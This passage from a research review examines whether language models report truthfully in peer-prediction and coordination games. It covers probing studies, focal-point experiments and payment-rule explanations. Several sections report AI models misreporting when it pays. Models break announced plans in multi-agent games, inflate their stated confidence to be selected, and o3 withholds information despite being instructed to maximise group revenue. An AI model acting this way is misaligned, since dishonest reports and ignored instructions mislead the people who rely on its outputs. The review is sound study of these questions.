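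Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, looked for such mistakes in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played repeated two-action games, a version of poker and a word game with a hidden impostor. The researchers trained *probes*, simple statistical models that read information from a language model's internal activity, and compared the probes' output with the language model's answers when asked. In four of five comparisons, the probes identified hidden facts about the game, such as an opponent's card or strategy, more accurately than the models' answers did.

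The probes were less accurate when a conclusion required several steps. In one test, an opponent was one of two types, so guessing would be right half the time. With the larger models, the probes identified the type more than 75 per cent of the time when it could be inferred from how often the opponent had chosen each action. When the opponent's habits also depended on the kind of round, accuracy fell below 65 per cent. The candy game also requires several steps, but it may be easier because it gives the player the exact probabilities and only one observation.

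The link from beliefs to actions was also weak. Sobotka and colleagues altered the models' internal activity to change their "beliefs" about the opponent's strategy. In the two-action games, this moved the models' choices in the expected direction in about 70 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent by chance. In poker, it shifted gpt-oss's choices in the expected direction no more often than chance.

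A simpler bias, towards the action listed first, matters more for binary reports. When the best reply to the inferred belief was listed first, the models often gave it a probability above 0.9. When it was listed second, they gave it much less on average, even if it was clearly the better reply. In the candy game, a model that usually picks the first option would seem to be playing a constant strategy, although the payment had not affected its choice. Stating the inferred belief in the prompt reduced this bias but did not reliably improve the models' overall earnings.

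In the two-action games, the prompt asked for only a single letter, so the models could not reason in writing before they answered. The results may differ for a model that can work through the probabilities first. The researchers chose open-weight models because probing requires access to a model's internals, which the developers of closed models do not provide.

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) needed only the models' outputs, so they could include GPT-5 (with minimal and high reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. For each model, they presented each medical case in separate conversations. In one, the model stated the probability that the patient had a certain condition. In another, it chose whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

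If the stated probability reflects all the model's information about a case, also seeing its decision should not help an observer predict the patient's true condition. In all 16 combinations of model setting and medical dataset, the decision did add information, though usually a modest amount. Including it reduced the error of a statistical prediction by about 5 per cent on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek R1, and by 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout. The decisions also tended to move in the right direction as the stated probability rose. They clearly failed to do so in only one combination, Llama 4 Scout on cases of childhood fever.

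Yamin and colleagues also told the models that a squared-error rule, which rewards honest estimates, would score their stated probabilities. GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 changed their answers about as much as they did when simply asked again. Llama 4 Scout changed its answers considerably more.

The results of Yamin and colleagues are more encouraging for the candy game than those of Sobotka and colleagues, at least for stronger models. Such a model's stated prediction that its peer will probably report GB is likely to be related to what the model does. But diagnosing a patient does not involve predicting another player, and the tasks did not reward misreporting. Yamin and colleagues note that their tests would not detect a sophisticated model that deliberately misreported its beliefs.

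### Will a model misreport when it pays?

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let models say one thing and do another. Five players first write a private plan, then announce in turn what they will do, and finally choose their actions after hearing all the announcements. The announcements are not binding, and making one does not reduce a player's payoff. The researchers tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in six games of ten rounds each.

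How often the models broke their announcements depended heavily on the game. When all five players were copies of the same model, Claude never broke an announcement in a game that pays everyone according to the lowest effort in the group, but did so 62 per cent of the time in one where somebody has to volunteer for a costly task. GPT-5.2 ranged from 15 to 97 per cent across the games, and Llama from 10 to 99 per cent. In the games with the most broken announcements, more than 90 per cent of the breaks already appeared in the models' private plans. A model's honesty in one game therefore doesn't reliably predict its honesty in another, and a model that seems truthful in ordinary use could still give false reports in the candy game.

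A false announcement does not by itself show that a model was pursuing its own payment. In a game where five diners split the bill, each player earns more by ordering the expensive meal, but all of them are better off if everyone orders the cheap one. GPT-5.2 typically announced the cheap meal and ordered the expensive one, as a selfish player might. Llama's announcements were false slightly more often, but it announced the expensive meal and ordered the cheap one. The Llama players earned 2.99 points each on average, and the GPT-5.2 players earned 2.00.

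The same ambiguity would arise in the candy game if a model reported GB while holding MM. The report could be a best reply to peers expected to say GB, or it could be an error. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) proposes an election benchmark that identifies in advance every false vote that would benefit the voter, so it can distinguish profitable manipulation from false votes that gain nothing.

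Claude's behaviour also changed with experience. In the restaurant game, it broke every announcement in the first round but only 6 per cent in the second, after it had seen the results. The figure stayed between 12 and 28 per cent in the remaining rounds. A one-round test of the candy game could produce very different results from a ten-round test, as it might with human players.

These announcements described what a player would do next, whereas a report in the candy game describes what the player has already seen. A broken announcement may reflect a change of mind, although the private plans make this unlikely in most cases. A model trained to be accurate may be more reluctant to misreport a candy, because doing so contradicts a fact stated in the prompt. The announcements also had no direct effect on earnings, while in peer prediction players are paid only for their reports.

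GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 are the most recent OpenAI and Anthropic models in any of these experiments. Both companies have since released more capable models, which may be better at working out a profitable report and may also be more or less likely to give it once they have found it.

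## Would language models settle on the same constant answer?

Under output agreement, a constant answer earns more than the truth only if other players give the same one, and players have to choose it without talking to each other. Truthful players in the candy game match 63 per cent of the time. Players who ignore their candies match more often than that only if more than about 75 per cent of them choose the same answer. If 70 per cent always say GB and 30 per cent always say MM, they match 58 per cent of the time.

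Researchers have tested whether language models can find a common answer this way, but only in games without private signals. Models might agree because they share a bias towards a label or a position in a list, because they reason about which answer stands out, or because they are copies of one model doing nearly the same calculation. Each explanation leads to a different prediction for the candy game.

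### How often do models match?

For *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, 16 language models and 301 people answered twelve requests, such as to name a city, a colour or a positive number. Depending on the condition, they were asked to give any valid answer, the same answer as another player, or a different one. People could earn a $1 bonus, while the models were only told that they would "receive a reward". Each model answered each request 50 times per condition, in separate conversations. The table shows the *agreement rate*, the chance that two randomly drawn answers are the same.

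| Pair | No reward for matching | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |
| Two runs of the same model | 58% | 72% | 27% |

Models matched much more often than people, but their lead was at least as large without a reward for matching. With the reward, matching rose by 14 to 17 percentage points in every row. Some of the models' increase may have come from the instruction to "Think thoroughly before you answer", which appeared only in the prompts that offered a reward. The prompts for matching and differing had the same wording apart from the goal, so the large gap between those two columns is better evidence that models respond to the incentive.

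The effect of rewards varied widely between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched itself 61 per cent of the time without a reward, 85 per cent when matching was rewarded and 12 per cent when differing was rewarded. Gemma 3 27B stayed at 92 or 93 per cent in all three conditions. Claude Sonnet 4 matched itself less often when matching was rewarded (79 per cent) than when it wasn't (89 per cent).

These rates do not carry over directly to a game with two answers, where players who answer uniformly at random match half the time. The nearest equivalent is a game devised by the economist Thomas Schelling, in which two people win if they name the same side of a coin. People do well by choosing heads. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* describes this game but does not test models on it.

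### Bias towards a position or a label

If two models favor the first option in a list, they will tend to agree when they see the same list in the same order. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, found this habit when they repeated an experiment that other researchers had run with about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each question offered a short list of options. Players either picked one for themselves, guessed what a partner would pick, or tried to choose the same option as the partner. The models answered every question 90 times, with the options in three orders.

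Aharon and colleagues multiplied the agreement rate by the number of options, so that random choice scores 1 and perfect agreement on a list of five scores 5. When the goal was to match, the average scores were:

| Questions | People | Three Llama models | Two Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

Models from the same family therefore coordinated about as well as people or better. When Aharon and colleagues pooled these five models with two open-weight OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, people clearly did better on the Nottingham questions. Models from different developers seem to have more trouble matching each other's answers.

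One question the models found hard had the options Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. Most people trying to match chose Florida. The models tended to choose whichever name came first, which did not help them agree because the order changed. Letting the gpt-oss models reason for longer did not improve their coordination. The larger one often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option anyway.

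In the candy game, a model with a position bias would always report whichever candy the prompt lists first, even if the other is more common. If every player sees the same order, they all match and earn 1. If each player sees an independent random order, they match half the time and earn 0.5 on average, less than they would earn by telling the truth. Shuffling would not remove a label bias, so a model that favours the name "M&M's" would keep reporting MM although GB is the more common candy. Neither bias depends on the payment rule, so both should also appear under a flat payment.

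### Reasoning about what stands out

Some of the answers in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* are hard to explain by bias alone. When models could name any positive number, they chose 1 about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent when they had to match another player. The letter "e" was only their fifth most popular choice without a reward for matching, but it made up half of all answers when there was one.

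The second example is more relevant here because "e" is the most common letter in English text, so models can apparently use frequency to coordinate. If the two constant answers have the same payoff, a model that reasons this way should choose GB, the more common candy, as many human players did. If the experimenter swapped the probabilities, the model should switch to MM.

However, the difference between 55 and 45 per cent is small, and other features might stand out more. For example, MM comes first in the story and is a famous brand. Players who reason sensibly can still fail to match if they settle on different features. Florida is a famous holiday destination, but Ontario is the only place on the list outside the United States. When Aharon and colleagues advised the models to choose the option most unlike the others, the models almost always chose Ontario. This let them match each other,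 but not the people who had chosen Florida.

Information about the partner can help players focus on the same feature. Another Nottingham question listed five times of the week, and most people who were trying to match chose Saturday night. The models usually split between two answers. When Aharon and colleagues told the models that they and their partner were both from Nottingham, the models chose Saturday night nearly every time and scored 4.74 out of 5. The same information did not help with the list of places.

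A forum post, *Can LLMs Coordinate?*, reports an informal test with reasoning models from five companies. The models received 75 short prompts and earned a point for each other model that gave exactly the same answer. GPT-5 averaged the most matches per prompt, 1.84 out of a possible 4, and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged the fewest, 1.64. Each pair of models agreed on about 43 per cent of the prompts on average. All five answered "7" when asked for a number between 1 and 10, but Grok 4 answered "Grok" when asked for an AI model. The test did not include human players or measure how often the models agreed when matching earned no points.

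One reader of the post objected that the models might be repeating patterns they had all learned, without reasoning about each other. The author replied with an extract from Claude's written reasoning, in which it looked for an answer that other models would also choose. Such text shows that the model recognised the problem, but not that the reasoning changed its answer. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* used another model to classify its players' reasoning. When matching was rewarded, the share of reasoning that considered what another player would find obvious rose by 68 percentage points, while the agreement rate rose by only 14 points.

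The two explanations can also overlap. Aharon and colleagues note that models often justified choosing the first option by assuming that another model would do the same. This reasoning is about salience but leads to the same answer as a position bias.

### Copies of the same model

Two copies of a model that read the same prompt perform the same calculation. Their answers can still differ because models normally choose their words partly at random. A number called the *temperature* sets how random the choice is. Removing the randomness completely makes the copies agree every time, even without a strategy for matching each other.

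Copies of the same model matched more often than different models in every column of the first table, including the one where a match meant no reward. Lowering the temperature raised the copies' agreement in all three conditions. In a separate test, the models first listed up to 100 valid answers and then picked one at random. Two runs of the same model then agreed only 12 per cent of the time, so a shortage of other answers did not cause the matching.

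In the candy game, copies of a model may read different prompts, because one may hold MM and the other GB. They will then use the same strategy but may give different reports. Two copies of a truthful model still match only 63 per cent of the time, while two copies of a model that always reports GB match every time. Being copies therefore gives the players no reason to prefer always reporting GB to always reporting MM, or to prefer either constant answer to the truth.

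This changes if a player knows that her peer is a copy of her and takes this into account. If she is certain that her peer will follow the same strategy as she does, she can compare 1 for a constant answer with 0.63 for the truth, and it no longer matters whether 15 per cent of her peers have already switched to GB. She also does not have to guess which constant answer her peer will choose, as long as her own choice does not depend on her candy. If a player holding MM chooses "always MM" and one holding GB chooses "always GB", both are telling the truth.

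There is little evidence so far that such reasoning helps models coordinate. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* also tested telling models that the other player was an identical copy. Their written reasoning changed, but their agreement rate when matching was rewarded rose by only 1.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

### When one answer pays more

Players can also use the payments to coordinate if one answer pays more than the other, as in the first treatment of the human experiment. Players face a similar choice in the *stag hunt*. Hunting stag pays the most, but only if enough others do too, while hunting hare pays less but carries no risk.

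*Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) tested groups that each consisted of copies of one of seven models, including GPT-5.2, Kimi K2.5 and Llama 3.1 8B. In the main version, with five players, choosing stag earned 4 if at least three players chose it and 0 otherwise, while choosing hare always earned 2. The software secretly reversed some players' choices before the others saw them. At least three players originally chose stag in 97 per cent of rounds when one player's choices were reversed, and in 78 per cent when four players' choices were reversed.

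These groups usually aimed for the better-paid outcome, even when much of what they saw suggested that others were not. But the players took turns and could read earlier choices, so they did not have to coordinate silently. The experiment also had no human comparison group. Hare is a safe choice, whereas no report in the candy game guarantees a payment under output agreement.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers. The models made matching choices in 62 to 85 per cent of rounds in coordination games. Their behaviour varied more in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, where a player can gain at a partner's expense. Cooperation rates in those games ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso cites human results for cooperation (about 37 per cent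 in one-round prisoner's dilemmas) but not for coordination.

The range for coordination is weaker evidence than it looks. It pools six games, including two stag hunts and a focal-point game, but also matching pennies, where one player wins by matching and the other by differing. Players could also see earlier rounds. Nine of the most advanced models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, played only against scripted opponents. If an opponent always picks the same option, a model can match it by copying its last move, without working out what another model would find obvious.

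Older models had trouble coordinating when the two players preferred different answers. Akata, Schulz and colleagues, in *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), studied the Battle of the Sexes, in which a couple wants to spend the evening together but one prefers football and the other ballet. If they choose the same option, the player who prefers it scores 10 and the other scores 7. Otherwise, both score 0. People often solve this by taking turns over several rounds.

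GPT-4 kept choosing the option it preferred when it played against a scripted player that alternated between the options, so their choices matched in only half of the rounds. Changing the names of the options or the currency made no difference. GPT-4 coordinated better, including with human players, when Akata and colleagues had it predict the other player's choice before making its own.

The other models in the study were Claude 2, Llama 2 70B and two OpenAI models from before GPT-4, so these results are mainly of historical interest. The candy game also lacks this conflict under output agreement, because a match on either answer gives both players the same reward.

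### Conventions in repeated play

A group playing many rounds may not need an obvious answer at the start, because it can settle on one through trial and error. In the *naming game*, for example, two players from a population each choose a name for the same thing and earn a reward if the names match. They then play with other partners, and each player knows only the results of its own encounters.

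Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli reported in *Science Advances* in 2025 that populations of language models playing this game settled on a common name. Some names won more often than others even when individual models had shown no preference between them. A small group of players who always used a different name could overturn an established one, a finding the researchers compare to results with human players.

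Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg argued that these results might come from the models' training data. They showed the game's prompt to a model and asked whether it recognised the setup. The model identified it as a coordination game, recommended repeating a choice after a successful match and predicted that the players would quickly converge. Barrie and Törnberg also argued that agreement was trivial because players in the experiment kept the name from their last successful match.

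Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) pointed out in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that the model had described a game between two players. When they asked several models directly, all of them answered that they were facing a single partner. If every player strictly repeated the first name that worked, different pairs would get stuck on different names and the population would never agree. A memorised outcome also would not explain why a few players that stuck to a different name could change the convention, or why populations of Llama 3.1 70B sometimes switched from one name to another without any such players.

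The reply makes a good case that the models were not reproducing a known result, since they could not have learned from any earlier study which name would win. It does not rule out an influence from training data. The models may well have learned from text that repeating a successful choice is sensible. Flint Ashery and colleagues accept this possibility, but argue that players would still have to adapt to the different names they encounter before the whole population could agree.

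Whatever its source, this habit could lead players of the candy game to a constant answer. Suppose two players start out truthful, and after their first match each keeps repeating the report that matched. Truthful players match on GB with probability 0.365 and on MM with probability 0.265, so the first match is on GB in 0.365 / 0.63, or 58 per cent, of cases. The players would therefore settle on GB more often than MM, even if neither had considered which candy was more common.

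The naming-game results are another reason to be cautious about single-round tests. A model with no preference between MM and GB in a single round might still belong to a group that regularly drifts towards one of them.

### What a private signal changes

In all these games, players can match without being dishonest. A model that names Paris because it predicts another model will do so has not made a false statement. In the candy game, a player who always reports GB misreports her candy whenever she holds MM, which is 45 per cent of the time, while one who always reports MM misreports 55 per cent of the time. A model that tries to coordinate with as few false reports as possible therefore has another reason to choose GB, and an experimenter could wrongly attribute that choice to reasoning about which candy is more common.

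The private signal also gives each player an alternative to coordinating on a constant answer. In the candy game, a player can report what she holds and will probably match a truthful peer, whereas in the city task, a player who does not think about her partner has no particular reason to expect a match.

The experiments suggest that if copies of one model all decided to ignore their candies, they would often choose the same constant answer. This is less certain for models from different developers, which agree less often and may notice different features. But none of the experiments shows how many models would decide to ignore their candies, which affects whether other models should do the same.

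## Does spelling out the payment rule change how the game is played?

Players may be more likely to abandon their signals if they know exactly what they are paid for. Under output agreement, theory predicts that a more explicit explanation of the payment rule will lead to more constant answers, because players can see that a shared constant answer pays more than the truth. Under the Dasgupta–Ghosh payment, it predicts fewer constant answers, as long as players can follow the calculation. No published experiment appears to have tested either prediction on language models. In other tasks, telling people and models more about their payments has made them more honest in some cases and less honest in others.

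### Six levels of explicitness

Besides the story of the houses and the candies, an experimenter could give each player:

1. no information about payment, only a request to report the candy
2. an assurance, such as "truthful answers maximise your pay"
3. the payment rule in words
4. the formula, with the probabilities needed to apply it
5. a table of the payment for every outcome
6. a list of the equilibria and what each one pays

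The table below shows what a player who cares only about her payment could work out at each level.

| Information | Output agreement | Dasgupta–Ghosh payment |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of pay | Nothing | Nothing |
| Assurance | Truth pays best, if she believes it | Truth pays best, if she believes it |
| Rule in words | A shared constant answer always matches | A shared constant answer gains nothing, if she considers both kinds of task together |
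| Formula | Constant answers earn 1, truth earns 0.63 | Constant answers earn 0, truth earns 0.125 |
| Payoff table | A shared constant answer always earns 1 | It is best to match on the bonus task and differ on the penalty tasks |
| List of equilibria | Constant answers earn 1, truth earns 0.63 | Truth and inversion earn 0.125, uninformative answers earn 0 |

The whole rule of output agreement is that a player earns 1 if her answer matches her peer's. She can see without any probabilities that no strategy beats matching every time. The payoff table makes this even clearer, because both cells where the players agree contain a 1. She still has to guess which constant answer her peers will choose. She can't work this out from the list of equilibria, since both constant answers earn the same, although language models might simply pick the one listed first.

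The Dasgupta–Ghosh payment also fits into a sentence, but its consequences are harder to see. A player has to notice that a shared constant answer matches on the penalty tasks as well as on the bonus task. To see that honesty earns more than zero, she must also realise that two candies from the same house agree more often than two from different houses. The payoff table does not help much with this:

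| | Match on penalty tasks | No match on penalty tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Match on bonus task | 0 | 1 |
| No match on bonus task | −1 | 0 |

The payment table might even lead a clever player away from the truth. It shows that she earns more by agreeing with her peer about the same house and disagreeing across different houses, and she could try to do this by basing her reports on the house numbers instead of her candies. Unless the experimenter has removed such shared cues, a list of equilibria that leaves them out would be wrong to present truth as the best-paid option.

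Correlated agreement pays the same as the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule in the candy game, but it takes longer to explain because the player must also know which pairs of reports count as a match. If the centre estimates those pairs from the reports, nobody can draw up an exact payoff table before the game. Explicit descriptions of a flat payment all mean that no report changes the payment.

### Is it true that honesty pays?

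The assurance that truthful answers maximise a player's pay can mean that she cannot gain by lying when the others are honest, or that the players could not all earn more by agreeing on some other strategy. Under some payment rules, only one of these is true.

| Payment rule | No gain from lying to honest peers | No shared strategy pays more than truth |
|---|---|---|
| Output agreement, candy game | True | False |
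| Output agreement, disappointed rater | False | False |
| Dasgupta–Ghosh or correlated agreement, candy game | True | True without shared cues |
| Flat payment | True, but so is the same claim about lying | True, but truth pays no more either |

Under output agreement in the candy game, the first claim can be self-fulfilling. If all the children believe it, they report truthfully, and truthful reporting is then each child's best reply. The claim stops being true for a child holding MM if more than about 15 per cent of her peers always say GB. For the disappointed rater in Miller and colleagues' example, the claim is false even if everyone believes it, because she expects honest peers to be satisfied.

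Lehmann thinks this kind of assurance may be deceptive, since nobody can guarantee that all the other respondents will be truthful. He cites a study in which truthful respondents did not maximise their expected rewards. He warns that respondents who discover this may stop trusting the researchers' instructions.

An experimenter could avoid the problem in the candy game by saying, "If the others answer truthfully, you will earn the most on average by answering truthfully too." This is true under output agreement, the Dasgupta–Ghosh payment and correlated agreement, provided that under the last two, players do not know which task is the bonus task. But the "if" clause might make players wonder whether the others will be truthful.

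### What happens when people hear that honesty pays

Lehmann uses the term "intimidation method" for assuring respondents that honesty pays without explaining how. He compares it to a psychology technique in which participants believe they are connected to a lie detector. The method depends only on people believing the claim, so it could work even if the researchers never calculated the payments.

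Most of the studies he reviews were meant to test the Bayesian truth serum, a payment rule under which people give their own answer and predict how others will answer. In one experiment by Weaver and Prelec (2013), participants who had to give real money donated 44 per cent of their earnings. A second group only had to say what they would give, and claimed 77 per cent. A third group also gave hypothetical answers but was told that honesty would pay, and claimed 47 per cent.

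Barrage and Lee (2010) asked students to vote on donating money to a public good. The share in favour was 40 per cent when the vote was real, 81 per cent when it was hypothetical, and 66 per cent when it was hypothetical but came with the assurance. The assurance affected only women and inexperienced respondents. In a study of people's answers about their own health, well-being and language knowledge, the assurance made no difference.

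These results show that a promise can change people's answers, but not that the payment rule would have done so by itself. Frank and colleagues (2017) partly separated the two effects. They asked people to report coin flips and dice rolls and offered more money for some results, which gave participants a reason to lie. The promise reduced the resulting bias, and showing participants their scores after each report added little. In another experiment by Weaver and Prelec, however, participants received only their scores, with no promise or explanation. Over time they claimed to recognise fewer made-up names, so they may have learned from the scores that such claims did not help them.

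The assurance is also easier to believe in these studies than it would be under output agreement. Participants overstated their generosity or claimed a better dice roll, but they had no payoff table showing that a shared false answer earned more. In the candy game, a player who received both the assurance and the list of equilibria could see that a shared constant answer paid more.

### What happens when people see the numbers

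Researchers rarely test people who understand how a peer-based payment works. Lehmann cites the marble experiment by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee as an exception because it fully explained the rewards without hinting that honesty was best. Their second study asked people whether they had broken safety guidance on infectious disease. Paying participants based on other people's answers led to 10 per cent more admissions, which suggests they were more honest about embarrassing behaviour, but they also reported understanding their task less well. In another study, a similar rule had no effect on truthful reporting.

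Karger and colleagues (2021), whose work Lehmann also reviews, used examples to convey the general idea of a rule without giving its exact workings. They told one group of online participants that accurately predicting the forecasts of a separate team of skilled forecasters would earn the most money. This group was more accurate than participants who were not paid for accuracy, and about as accurate as those paid for predicting the real outcome. But the skilled forecasters were paid for their own accuracy, so participants had no reason to expect them to give the same answer every time. The result therefore supports giving participants a clear explanation only when the people they are matching have their own reason to be honest.

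Even when a rule does make honesty best, the details can get in the way. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, told students in Pittsburgh the probability that a randomly selected urn was red, then asked them to report that probability. As in the candy game, the truthful answer was in front of them and took no effort to find. They could win $8, and their report *q* determined their chance of winning:

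- if the urn was red, the chance was 1 − (1 − *q*)²
- if the urn was blue, the chance was 1 − *q*²

Suppose the true probability that the urn is red is 0.8. An honest report gives a 96 per cent chance of winning if the urn is red and a 36 per cent chance if it is blue, or 84 per cent overall. A report of 0.7 gives 91 and 51 per cent, or 83 per cent overall. A student who looks at the separate chances may prefer 0.7, because it gains 15 points if the urn is blue and loses only 5 if it is red. To see why this is a mistake, she has to remember that the urn is four times as likely to be red.

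In the main treatment, the instructions said that truthful reporting maximised the chance of winning, and the screen showed the two chances for any report the student was considering. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2020) report in *Belief Elicitation*, a working-paper version of the study, that more than 40 per cent of answers were wrong with this information and only 15 per cent of participants consistently told the truth. The false reports tended towards the middle of the scale.

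When the researchers withheld the numbers, false reports were much less common and no longer leaned towards the middle. In another treatment, students gradually learned the numbers from feedback after each round. They gave few false reports at first, but eventually gave as many as students who had seen the numbers from the start. With a calculator that combined the two chances into one, false reports no longer leaned towards the middle but remained frequent.

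Danz and colleagues propose two minimum conditions for a rule that works in practice. Information about the incentives should make people more truthful, and most people should choose the supposedly best option when they see only the payments. The rule they tested failed both. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) conclude in a later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, that the most popular methods for eliciting beliefs also fail, and that their incentives discourage truthful reports.

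The pull towards the middle cannot occur in the candy game, which has only two possible reports. But players could misread the Dasgupta–Ghosh table in a similar way. A player who notices that she can lose 1 by reporting honestly may think a constant answer is safer, but it is safer only if her peer gives the same constant answer. Against an honest peer, a player who always says GB loses 1 about 25 per cent of the time (0.45 × 0.55) and earns nothing on average.

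### Explaining truthful rules to models

The clearest tests of explaining rules to language models use auctions. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so bidding one's true value is the best strategy whatever the others do. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B in such auctions and in a school-admissions procedure where ranking schools honestly is always best. All four models bid less than their true values on average and misreported some of their school preferences.

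A text that laid out the possible outcomes roughly halved the errors in both tasks. In the school task, a short explanation of why honesty was safe reduced the average ranking error from 4.2 to 0.2 per cent. It said that if one school rejects a student, her next choice considers her. Unlike a bare assurance, this explanation gives the reason, but the model does not have to do the calculation itself.

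Other prompts, which asked the models to plan through the rounds of the admissions procedure or to form beliefs about their opponents, made them play worse overall. Beliefs about opponents are unnecessary in these games but essential under output agreement. Zhu and colleagues' results are therefore a reason to expect belief prompts to change models' reports, but they don't show in which direction.

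They also compared the models' bids with the short plans the models wrote beforehand. The explanations that improved the bids did not correspondingly increase the signs of strategic understanding in the plans. In the candy game, a model could likewise respond to a payoff table without mentioning equilibria, or discuss equilibria at length and still report the candy it holds.

Describing the same payments in different words can change how models play. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, described a sealed-bid auction as if a clock were raising the price. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku then bid more truthfully, as people do with this description. Gemini 2.0 Flash did not, but its bids were already close to truthful. The reasoning model GPT-5-mini's bids were almost perfect in the settings with usable data, so an explanation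 could hardly have improved them.

Most of these models are well behind the current best, and Zhu and colleagues deliberately chose models that still made mistakes. More capable models may need less help to see that honesty is best in an auction. Under output agreement, they could also be better at finding the strategy of always giving the same answer from a one-sentence description of the rule.

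### When the stated payment rewards exaggeration

*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* uses confidence reports to test what models do when an explanation reveals that a false report would benefit them, which the auction studies cannot show. In each group, six models (two copies each of Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro) each propose search results for a question and state how confident they are that the results are relevant. The system selects the two models that report the highest confidence. The experiment covers 200 questions.

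When the prompt mentioned a benefit from being selected, the models raised their confidence by an average of 0.218 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with when they were simply asked again. Of the models that had been too unsure to be selected, 95.8 per cent reported enough confidence to pass the original cutoff. Adding a proper scoring rule, which penalized them for inaccurate confidence, reduced the average increase to 0.070, but 51.6 per cent still passed the cutoff.

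The scoring rule may have made the models more honest than their payments justified. In the settings listed for these experiments, being selected is worth 1, and the penalty for exaggerating by *d* is *d*², which is always less than 1. A model that knew the cutoff would therefore always gain by exaggerating just enough to be selected. Models that did not do this may have been unsure of the cutoff, failed to compare the reward with the penalty, or responded more to the mention of accuracy than to the size of the penalty.

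A second experiment gave the models a tool that listed the expected payment for every permitted report but did not mark the best one. The models used it under the same rule as before and under two *compensated* rules, which subtract the benefit of being selected so that honesty pays best.

| Payment rule, with expected payments shown | Average distance from original confidence | Passed the cutoff by changing their report |
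|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule without compensation | 0.325 | 75.3% |
| Scoring rule with compensation | 0.007 | 2.1% |
| Compensation plus a charge for displacing others | 0.014 | 0.8% |

The prompts had the same structure in all three conditions, so the difference must come from the payments. Under the rule without compensation, reports were also further from the original confidence than in the first experiment, where the distance was 0.225. Listing the payments may have helped models find the profitable lie, but the models could also see the competing reports this time, so the comparison with the first experiment is less reliable.

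These results are the best evidence that models can act on stated payments if someone does the calculation for them. The models chose a report with the highest listed payment in 78 to 94 per cent of cases, depending on the rule. By contrast, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 hardly reacted when Yamin and colleagues only told them about a scoring rule, but those models had no obvious reason to misreport.

The competing reports in the confidence study were fixed, but a player in the candy game does not know what her peer will report. To give her the same kind of list, an experimenter has to assume a strategy for the peer and calculate the expected payments. The next table does this for a child who holds MM. For the Dasgupta–Ghosh payment, it gives the chance of a match if the house is the bonus task, minus the chance of a match if it is the penalty task.

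| Assumed peer | Output agreement: say MM | Output agreement: say GB | Dasgupta–Ghosh: say MM | Dasgupta–Ghosh: say GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 0.589 | 0.411 | 0.139 | −0.139 |
| Always says GB | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Under output agreement, the report that looks best depends on the assumption about the peer. An experimenter would be recommending honesty by printing only the first row, or a lie by printing only the second. Under the Dasgupta–Ghosh payment, lying is no more profitable than telling the truth in either row.

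### Instructions and incentives

A model may also follow its instructions regardless of the payments. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, studied this in groups of ten copies of the same model. Each copy had tasks that required information held by others. Sharing information cost the sender nothing and earned it nothing, but the prompt told every copy to maximise the group's total revenue. A model that followed this instruction would share whatever the others asked for.

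Some models shared far less than that. OpenAI's o3 completed 17 per cent of the tasks that perfect cooperation would have allowed, while Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79 per cent. When software answered all requests for information automatically, o3 reached 95 per cent, so it could do the rest of the job. In its private reasoning, o3 often treated information as something to bargain with, although the game had no trading.

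The researchers then tried three remedies. The first was an explicit policy of requesting what you need, sending what others ask for and submitting finished tasks at once. The second was a bonus for sharing, worth 10 per cent of a task's value. The third was hiding some information, including how much the other copies had earned. Its effects varied the most, from a 114 per cent rise in completed tasks for GPT-4.1-mini to a 15 per cent fall for Claude Sonnet 4. The table compares the policy with the bonus.

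| Model | Change in completed tasks with explicit policy | Change with sharing bonus |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | +82.6% | +190.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | +99.3% | +74.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +78.0% | +46.8% |
| o3-mini | +25.3% | +19.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +5.9% | −4.7% |

Three other models, not in the table, also did better with the policy than with the bonus, so o3 was the only one of the eight that did better with the bonus. Some of the differences are small, and each condition had only five runs per model. The policy also told models how to request information and when to submit tasks, while the bonus rewarded only sharing. The comparison therefore doesn't show that instructions are generally stronger than incentives, only that models can differ in which they respond to more.

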